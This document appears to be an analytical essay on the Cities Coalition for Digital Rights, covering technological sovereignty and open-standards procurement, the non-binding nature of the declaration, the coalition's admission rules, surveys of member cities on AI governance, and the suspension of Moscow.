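Barcelona's programme goes further than the principle. By September 2017, over a year before the launch, the city had a guide to technological sovereignty. In its later policy, the city promises to use open standards for all digital services, prioritise free software when buying, publish its own software where possible and avoid depending on one provider. Suppliers may keep the rights to what they develop if they release it under a free licence.

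Bria and Bain, in *Barcelona Manifesto in Favour of Technological Sovereignty and Digital Rights for Cities*, are stricter. Francesca Bria was Barcelona's technology chief, and the advisers included Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, and Mitchell Baker of Mozilla. Bria and Bain define technological sovereignty as a city's full control and autonomy over its information and communications technology. They say cities should consider other software only when nobody offers free software, and no resident should have to run non-free software to use a city service.

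New York's 2016 guidelines for connected devices, such as sensors and smart street lights, are more pragmatic. In *Operations + Sustainability*, the City of New York asks for modular systems that use open standards "where possible", to avoid depending on a single vendor. The parts of a modular system can come from different companies, and the city can replace one part without replacing the whole system. The World Economic Forum's *Will technology not only make our cities smarter, but more equal too?* (2016) explains that there was also an administrative reason, since several agencies might buy different systems that then had to share data.

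Principle five is compatible with either approach, since neither free software nor technological sovereignty appears in it. Both appear in the booklet's actions, which are for a city to have an "existing or planned" technological sovereignty policy, require open standards in procurement, and promote open source. Requiring open standards is the most demanding of these, because it would change what a city can buy.

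#### Buying noise sensors

Suppose a city wants 1,000 noise sensors (the prices here are invented). Company A charges €1,000 each, or €1 million in total, but its sensors send data in a private format that only A's software can read. Company B charges €1,200 each, or €1.2 million in total, and its sensors use an open standard. A's lower price would tempt most officials.

Five years later the city wants 500 more sensors, and the normal price is still €1,000. With the open system, it can buy them from anyone for €500,000, bringing the total to €1.7 million. With A's system, it must either buy from A or replace everything, and 1,500 new sensors would cost €1.5 million. A can therefore charge almost €3,000 for each extra sensor before switching becomes cheaper for the city.

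The closed system costs more if A charges over €1,400 for each extra sensor. If A charges less, or the city never expands the system, the city will have spent an extra €200,000 on B for protection it didn't need. Open standards work like insurance here, so a city can spend too much on them.

A good contract can also reduce the risk. New York's guidelines call for clear terms on who owns the system and the data, a fair and transparent price for later additions, and penalties if the system doesn't perform. Barcelona would require the city's preliminary report to include an option based on open technology. That option would also help with the software that displays the readings, because an open standard lets the city replace the sensors but not repair a closed program.

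### The case for city control

In *Building digital cities from the ground up*, Bria (2019) describes Barcelona's aim as using technology to give residents more power. Barcelona City Council made a more practical argument in its 2017 guide, complaining that a few companies held most of the knowledge about managing the city with technology. A city in that position can't easily judge a supplier's price or fix a fault itself.

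Barcelona City Council's *The right to the (digital) city*, an essay on the city's website, argues that sensors and algorithms now help run transport, energy and health care, so a city that loses control of them finds it harder to choose its own policies in those areas. This seems right. If a company's closed software sets bus timetables, a council that wants more buses in poor districts may have to wait for the company. But the council could get much of what it needs by contract, without owning the software or running the servers.

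The most obvious objection to free software is cost. Bria and Bain reply that its long-term value exceeds any short-term saving from the alternatives, but they give no figures, and the sensor example shows that this depends on the case. Their purchasing rule would also oblige a city to choose a poor free program over a good closed one. Barcelona's actual policy is more sensible, since the city gives free software priority without excluding other software, and its IT institute pays for migration project by project.

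A lack of skills may be a larger problem, especially for small cities. Open code is of little use to a city if nobody there understands it, and the city can end up depending on one contractor or two employees instead of one software company. Bria and Bain suggest training staff, pooling budgets and sharing software between cities. Decidim is good evidence that sharing can work, though someone still has to maintain each city's copy. Decidim's users include the European Commission and New York, according to Barcelona City Council's *Barcelona reinforces its leadership in digital and democratic innovation* (2025).

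Outsiders can inspect open code for faults, but this improves security only if they bother to look. Connecting city systems creates a separate risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an attacker who breaks into a sensor network could reach the emergency alert system if the two are connected. This is an argument against careless connection more than against open standards, since two systems can use the same data format without sharing a network. Security is a stronger objection to Bria and Bain's demand that cities control their own hardware, because a small city may protect its servers less well than a large cloud company would.

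The objection about surveillance is the hardest to answer. Technological sovereignty moves power from suppliers to the city, which can also misuse it. A city that owns its cameras and the software behind them can track people without asking a company's permission. Principle five does not limit this. New York's guidelines allow for "special circumstances" in policing and security, where the risk to residents is probably greatest. Three months after the launch, EPIC (2019), an American privacy group, told New York to collect less personal data and give the public more say in new services.

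City control is safer when a court or regulator can overrule the city. Supporters of city control can fairly point out that voters can remove a council but not a supplier, and that Bria and Bain pair sovereignty with privacy. But elections come every few years, and a resident may need help sooner. The essay *Technological Sovereignty?*, from CCCB Lab, the research blog of a Barcelona cultural centre, offers a better answer by tying sovereignty to equity, justice and redress.

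### Cloud and AI purchases in 2025 and 2026

The principle applies to newer purchases without much change. Before signing a cloud contract, a city can ask whether it could export its data in an open format and whether another company could run the same software. With AI, it can also ask whether it could switch models or run one on its own machines. In its 2024 recommendations, the coalition called for procurement standards that include impact assessments and checklists for AI vendors. These would help with bias and privacy, but a vendor could pass both and still make it hard for the city to switch to a competitor.

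Some signatory cities have moved towards open technology since then. In June 2025 Lyon announced that it would gradually replace Microsoft's office software with open-source alternatives, to depend less on American suppliers. In October Barcelona became, by its own account, the first city to endorse the United Nations Open Source Principles, and it promised a permanent forum to work towards a city pact on digital rights and open technologies. The endorsement is a statement of policy, and Barcelona's announcement doesn't mention any cloud or AI contract that would change because of it.

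*The Coalition drives digital rights reflection* (2025), by the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, describes a November 2025 session where officials from Reykjavik, Porto and Brussels discussed how procurement can strengthen or weaken digital rights. The summary gives no example of a city changing or refusing a purchase because of digital rights. Such examples would be more useful to other cities than another statement of the principle.

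## What does signing require, and what have cities done?

A city that signs the declaration makes a political commitment but takes on no legal duty. The cities call their five principles "evolving" and attach no deadlines, complaints procedure or penalties to them. At the launch, the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights expected the principles to "set the agenda for further policy discussions".

The Charter isn't binding either, since the IRPC can't make law. But its rights mostly restate ones in UN human rights treaties, so a resident can trace an article to a treaty and, in some countries, invoke that treaty in court. The declaration's principles, which say what "should" happen, rarely give residents that option, and they don't make anyone responsible for the result.

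A Londoner who can't afford broadband almost certainly couldn't hold the city to principle one in court. English courts can hold a public body to a promise only if it is clear, unambiguous and without relevant qualifications. Principle one is a statement that everyone "should have access" to affordable internet, with no price, date or responsible office. Residents have a stronger case under a law on the same subject, such as data protection law, or under a local rule. Portland, Oregon, a signatory city, bans private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, and people injured by a violation can sue. Without a rule like that, a resident can quote the declaration to a councillor or journalist and hope to embarrass the city.

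Cities have also adopted the text in different ways. Grenoble's council voted to join, and Helsinki's mayor decided for that city. Toronto attached its copy to a council report on its Digital Infrastructure Plan, which sets out how the city makes decisions about technology. The plan has its own principles. Schaeffer Nonose and Jansen, in *Mainstreaming human rights in the digital transformation of cities*, list six, including privacy and security, democracy and transparency, and "digital autonomy", which is close to principle five. They trace the plan to worries about Sidewalk Toronto, a company's proposal for a "smart city" district on the waterfront. So the declaration probably supported a policy Toronto already needed rather than causing it.

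### Joining the coalition

A city applies by reviewing a checklist and filling in a form. The Cities Coalition for Digital Rights presents the checklist as "examples of actions" and adds that it "would be useful to indicate one action in each area", which makes it closer to a questionnaire than an admission test. Several actions need only be planned, and European cities already have to do others. For example, one action is to have a data protection office, and the GDPR already requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer. The checklist gives no date for a later review and doesn't specify who would check the answers.

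The cities' entries in the coalition's 2019 booklet are uneven. Kansas City describes an ordinance that requires its leaders to report publicly on progress towards the city's goals, and Portland describes a plan with 17 actions against unequal access. But the entries for Los Angeles, Moscow and Cary, in North Carolina, each consist of a web link, and Lyon's is blank. These cities may have written more on their application forms, since the booklet was partly publicity.

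Global Cities Hub, a Geneva organisation that connects cities with the UN, describes stricter requirements than those in the checklist. It says a city must have made a clear political commitment and "demonstrate" that it is developing policies and projects to protect digital rights in practice. This may be how the coalition assesses the forms.

Although joining is easy, the coalition grew more slowly than it hoped. It had 26 members in April 2019, when it set out to sign up 100 cities in 100 days, as Andrews (2019) reported in *Twenty-six cities sign up to protect digital rights*. UN-Habitat put the target at 100 new cities. Nine months later, UN-Habitat (2020) counted 45 members. The coalition had 49 in 2021, according to Calzada and colleagues, and "over 50" in October 2023, according to its own *CC4DR presented its Global Package for Digital Human Rights in cities* (2023).

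#### The 2023 draft

By early 2023 the coalition had warned in its *CC4DR City-Members' Commitment Package*, a draft sent to members for comment, that without reorganisation its "future existence is not assured". The reason was a shortage of staff time. One person in Barcelona worked on the coalition for 15 to 20 hours a week and one in Amsterdam for 10 to 16, which together made at most about one full-time job for more than 50 cities.

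The draft proposed two kinds of membership. An "observing" city would have to:

- sign the declaration and give a technology or data office responsibility for digital rights;
- assess its whole administration with the coalition's self-assessment tool;
- carry out at least two local digital rights initiatives;
- name a contact person, attend the annual meetings and spread the coalition's messages.

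A "leading" city would do all this and make at least two further contributions, such as a staff member for eight hours a week, a regional chapter or money for a project. No city would pay a membership fee. The founding cities would have no special role, and a board of five to nine senior officials or deputy mayors would decide on applications.

The two initiatives are the most important change, because plans alone would no longer be enough. But the draft has no procedure for checking whether a city has kept its promises, or for removing one that hasn't. A city could also complete its self-assessment without involving its politicians, since the coalition considered political involvement "not strictly necessary".

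The coalition probably never adopted these rules. The package it presented to 32 cities in Bordeaux that October includes six "missions" and three services but doesn't mention observing or leading members. It did partly address the staffing problem. According to the coalition's *Looking forward to 2024*, two cities lead each mission, which spreads the work across 12 cities, including Helsinki and Maceió, Brazil.

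#### The rules in 2026

In 2026 the coalition was still sending applicants to the checklist, in the invitation at the end of its *Cities at the Front Line of Democracy*. At the annual meeting in Porto, members discussed turning the network into a not-for-profit organisation, according to *Cities shaping their digital rights future at the CC4DR Annual Meeting 2025* (2025). By November 2025 the coalition reported "significant progress" towards adopting by-laws, but it doesn't seem to have announced that it has adopted them. By-laws would be the obvious place for rules on admission, suspension and expulsion.

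### Turning principles into procedures

The 2022 guide by Schaeffer Nonose of UN-Habitat and Jansen of the coalition is the most serious attempt to explain what a city should do after signing. It has three parts. "Foundations" are the values a city commits to, "structures" are the offices and procedures that make officials act on them, and "tools" are methods for particular jobs, such as registering sensors or measuring the digital divide.

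The structures consist of 15 mechanisms, the first of which is publishing a declaration. The others include a political leader accountable for digital rights, staff training, an outside advisory council, human rights conditions in procurement, and an annual report with measurable targets that the city council could debate.

Two of the mechanisms would help with the declaration's lack of any remedy. Suppose a resident believes that a city's software has unfairly put them at the bottom of a housing list. Under the guide, the city would have assessed the software's effect on human rights before, during and after its introduction, and filed the results where auditors can find them. The resident could also complain to an ombuds office or anti-discrimination office with a digital remit. The office might not have the power to change the decision, but it would have a duty to look at it. However,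 the guide is only advice, and a city can sign the declaration without setting up either mechanism.

The Digital Rights Governance Framework was meant to test the same approach in cities. UN-Habitat, the coalition and two other city networks, Eurocities and United Cities and Local Governments, developed it with support from Open Society Foundations. UN-Habitat's *Four cities selected to pilot a digital rights governance framework* (2022) lists Brussels, Dublin, Sofia and Tirana as the pilot cities, and describes the help offered as technical advice and support with problems the cities had chosen.

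Dublin produced three teaching modules, for young people, council staff and community groups. Brussels produced a Digital Rights Charter with new commitments and actions. Sofia set out to assess its own maturity and write a strategy, and Tirana worked on raising awareness among officials, according to the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights. These projects could be useful, especially the training. But the Brussels charter is mostly another declaration, and none of the four projects seems to have given residents a new way to complain or appeal.

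Much of the coalition's recent activity also aims to raise awareness. Its International Digital Rights Days began in December 2024. The coalition's *International Digital Rights Days 2024* reports 22 participating cities and more than 2,350 in-person attendees, although the coalition later put the number of cities at over 30. For the second edition, according to the coalition's *Cities unite to defend human rights in the digital age*, Leipzig held an exhibition, young people in The Hague performed rap and spoken word about their digital lives, and Helsinki ran a webinar for city staff on designing services. Helsinki's webinar is the most likely of these to change how a city treats its residents, because the people attending build the services.

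### What surveys of the cities found

The main study of the signatory cities is by Calzada and colleagues, who sent a questionnaire to 13 of them in November 2020. One representative answered for each city. Asked to rank the five principles, the cities put access first and transparency of algorithms last. In a separate question about priorities, they also ranked accountable decision-making in AI last. The timing probably moved access up the ranking, since schools had moved online and 11 of the 13 cities said that Covid-19 had affected their digital rights priorities. The rankings are relative, so a low rank doesn't mean that a city thought algorithms unimportant.

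The question on AI is more revealing. The researchers asked about specific projects and whether the city had assessed the risks to digital rights. The answers fall roughly into four groups:

| Answer | Cities |
|---|---|
| Reported an assessment or ethics review | Amsterdam, London, Porto |
| Reported partial safeguards | New York, Vienna |
| "Not yet", or probably not | Glasgow, Portland, San Antonio, Toronto |
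| Named projects or a strategy but no assessment | Barcelona, Long Beach, Los Angeles, Milan |

Toronto's representative, for example, didn't believe that anyone had assessed the chatbot the city introduced during the pandemic. Porto had assessed all its projects, but only for data protection, which is narrower than digital rights. The answers are hard to count because the question combined two things, so "not yet" could mean that a city had no assessment or that it had no AI. Still, only three of the 13 cities clearly reported a review, and these were some of the coalition's most enthusiastic members.

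The researchers chose the 13 cities because they had actively run the coalition's 2020 general assembly, and call them its "avant-garde". The other 36 members had probably done less. Two of the researchers were responsible for the coalition at Barcelona City Council, and Barcelona was one of the cities studied. The answers are officials' descriptions of their own work, and nobody checked them against documents or asked residents. I therefore trust the admissions of weakness more than the paper's conclusion that the cities had taken "an active position" on digital rights. The study is also six years old and predates ChatGPT.

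Toronto and New York ran a newer survey for the coalition in May and June 2024. The coalition's *CC4DR Mission 3* reports that 88% of respondents considered data ethics in AI very or absolutely important, but only 31% had a process for reviewing it. Of 17 respondents, 76% had no policy on AI, though most planned to write one. Only 29 city representatives started the survey, and 13 finished it. The coalition also circulated it among colleague organisations, so some answers may come from outside its membership. The coalition warns against generalising from the results, but the respondents were mostly people already interested in digital ethics, so the gap between what they believed and what their cities did is probably no smaller elsewhere.

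In its February 2025 recommendations on AI policy, the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights advised cities to set up a register of their AI systems and a framework for assessing each algorithm's impact. This suggests that such measures were not yet widespread among signatory cities more than six years after the launch.

Independent evidence is scarcer and less direct. In *Building AI Governance in Municipalities from the Ground Up*, Sieber (2026) found that Canadian municipalities rely on outsourced AI systems and that their governance of AI lacks public participation. Toronto and Montreal are both signatories, but Sieber studied Canadian local government, not the coalition, so the findings can't be attributed to either city. They do suggest that principles four and five remain hard to put into practice.

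Nobody seems to have compared signatory cities with similar cities that didn't sign. The comparison would be difficult because the cities most likely to join were already working on digital rights. Grenoble, for instance, was using free software in its schools when it joined, and might well have continued without the declaration. A good study would need to follow both groups from before 2018 and use evidence an outsider can check, such as procurement rules, published assessments and what happened to complaints.

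### Moscow

Moscow is the hardest case for the coalition's admission process. The coalition's *Statement on the suspension of Moscow's membership* says the city joined in November 2019, but Moscow already appears in the booklet, which the coalition published that July. The 2021 study by Calzada and colleagues still listed it as a member.

During those years the city was building one of the world's largest facial recognition systems. It began using live recognition on its street cameras in early 2020 and introduced payment by face across the metro in October 2021. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) that using facial recognition to identify and arrest a man after his peaceful protest in the Moscow metro in August 2019 had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The police answer to the federal government, but the city ran the cameras. These uses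 are very hard to reconcile with principle two, which promises anonymity in physical places as well as online.

Membership gave Moscow some good publicity in the meantime. A trade site promoted the city's online referendum system and other projects in an article headlined *Cities Coalition for Digital Rights endorses Smart Moscow* (Smart Cities World Forums). The headline had the endorsement backwards, since Moscow had endorsed the coalition's principles.

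The coalition suspended Moscow on 2 March 2022, six days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its stated reasons were the invasion and the closure of independent media, both actions of the Russian state. It didn't mention surveillance, and it had apparently made no earlier public objection to the city's own cameras. It also cited freedom of expression and democracy as "core principles". Free expression appears only in the declaration's preamble, so the preamble has had at least one practical consequence.

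Amsterdam and Barcelona issued the statement as the coalition's managing cities. Moscow's suspension applies "until further notice", and it is very probably still in force, since the coalition's news archive shows no reinstatement up to December 2025.

The coalition's two part-time officials could hardly have investigated every member's cameras. A strict rule on facial recognition would also have caused trouble for London, whose police have used it live since 2020. But Londoners can challenge its use in independent courts and a free press, which Muscovites could not realistically do. The coalition could have added questions to its checklist about whether applicants used live facial recognition and whether residents could challenge it.

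### Is signing only symbolic?

Critics of such declarations argue that they require little and let governments look principled without changing anything. Moscow's example supports this view, as does a checklist on which plans count. Karppinen and Puukko, media researchers whom Calzada and colleagues discuss, make a related criticism of digital rights in general, calling the concept "vague and malleable" and pointing out that the powerful can use the language of rights too.

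Karppinen and Puukko also reply that people who take part in these initiatives exchange ideas, and that over time their principles may become clearer and perhaps enter the rules of institutions. The best evidence for this is technical work between cities. In January 2023 the coalition reported that nine European cities had set a common standard for algorithm registers, so other cities don't have to design their own. Dublin's training modules could help staff in a similar way. It helps that signing requires little, because a small city with no digital rights officer can join and learn from Amsterdam or Helsinki.

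This is a reasonable defence of the network, but less so of the signature, since cities could share a register standard without signing the declaration. The defence also depends on officials having time to take part. In the 2020 survey, cities reported that their political leaders mostly backed digital rights as a strategy but gave less support to learning from other cities and working within the coalition.
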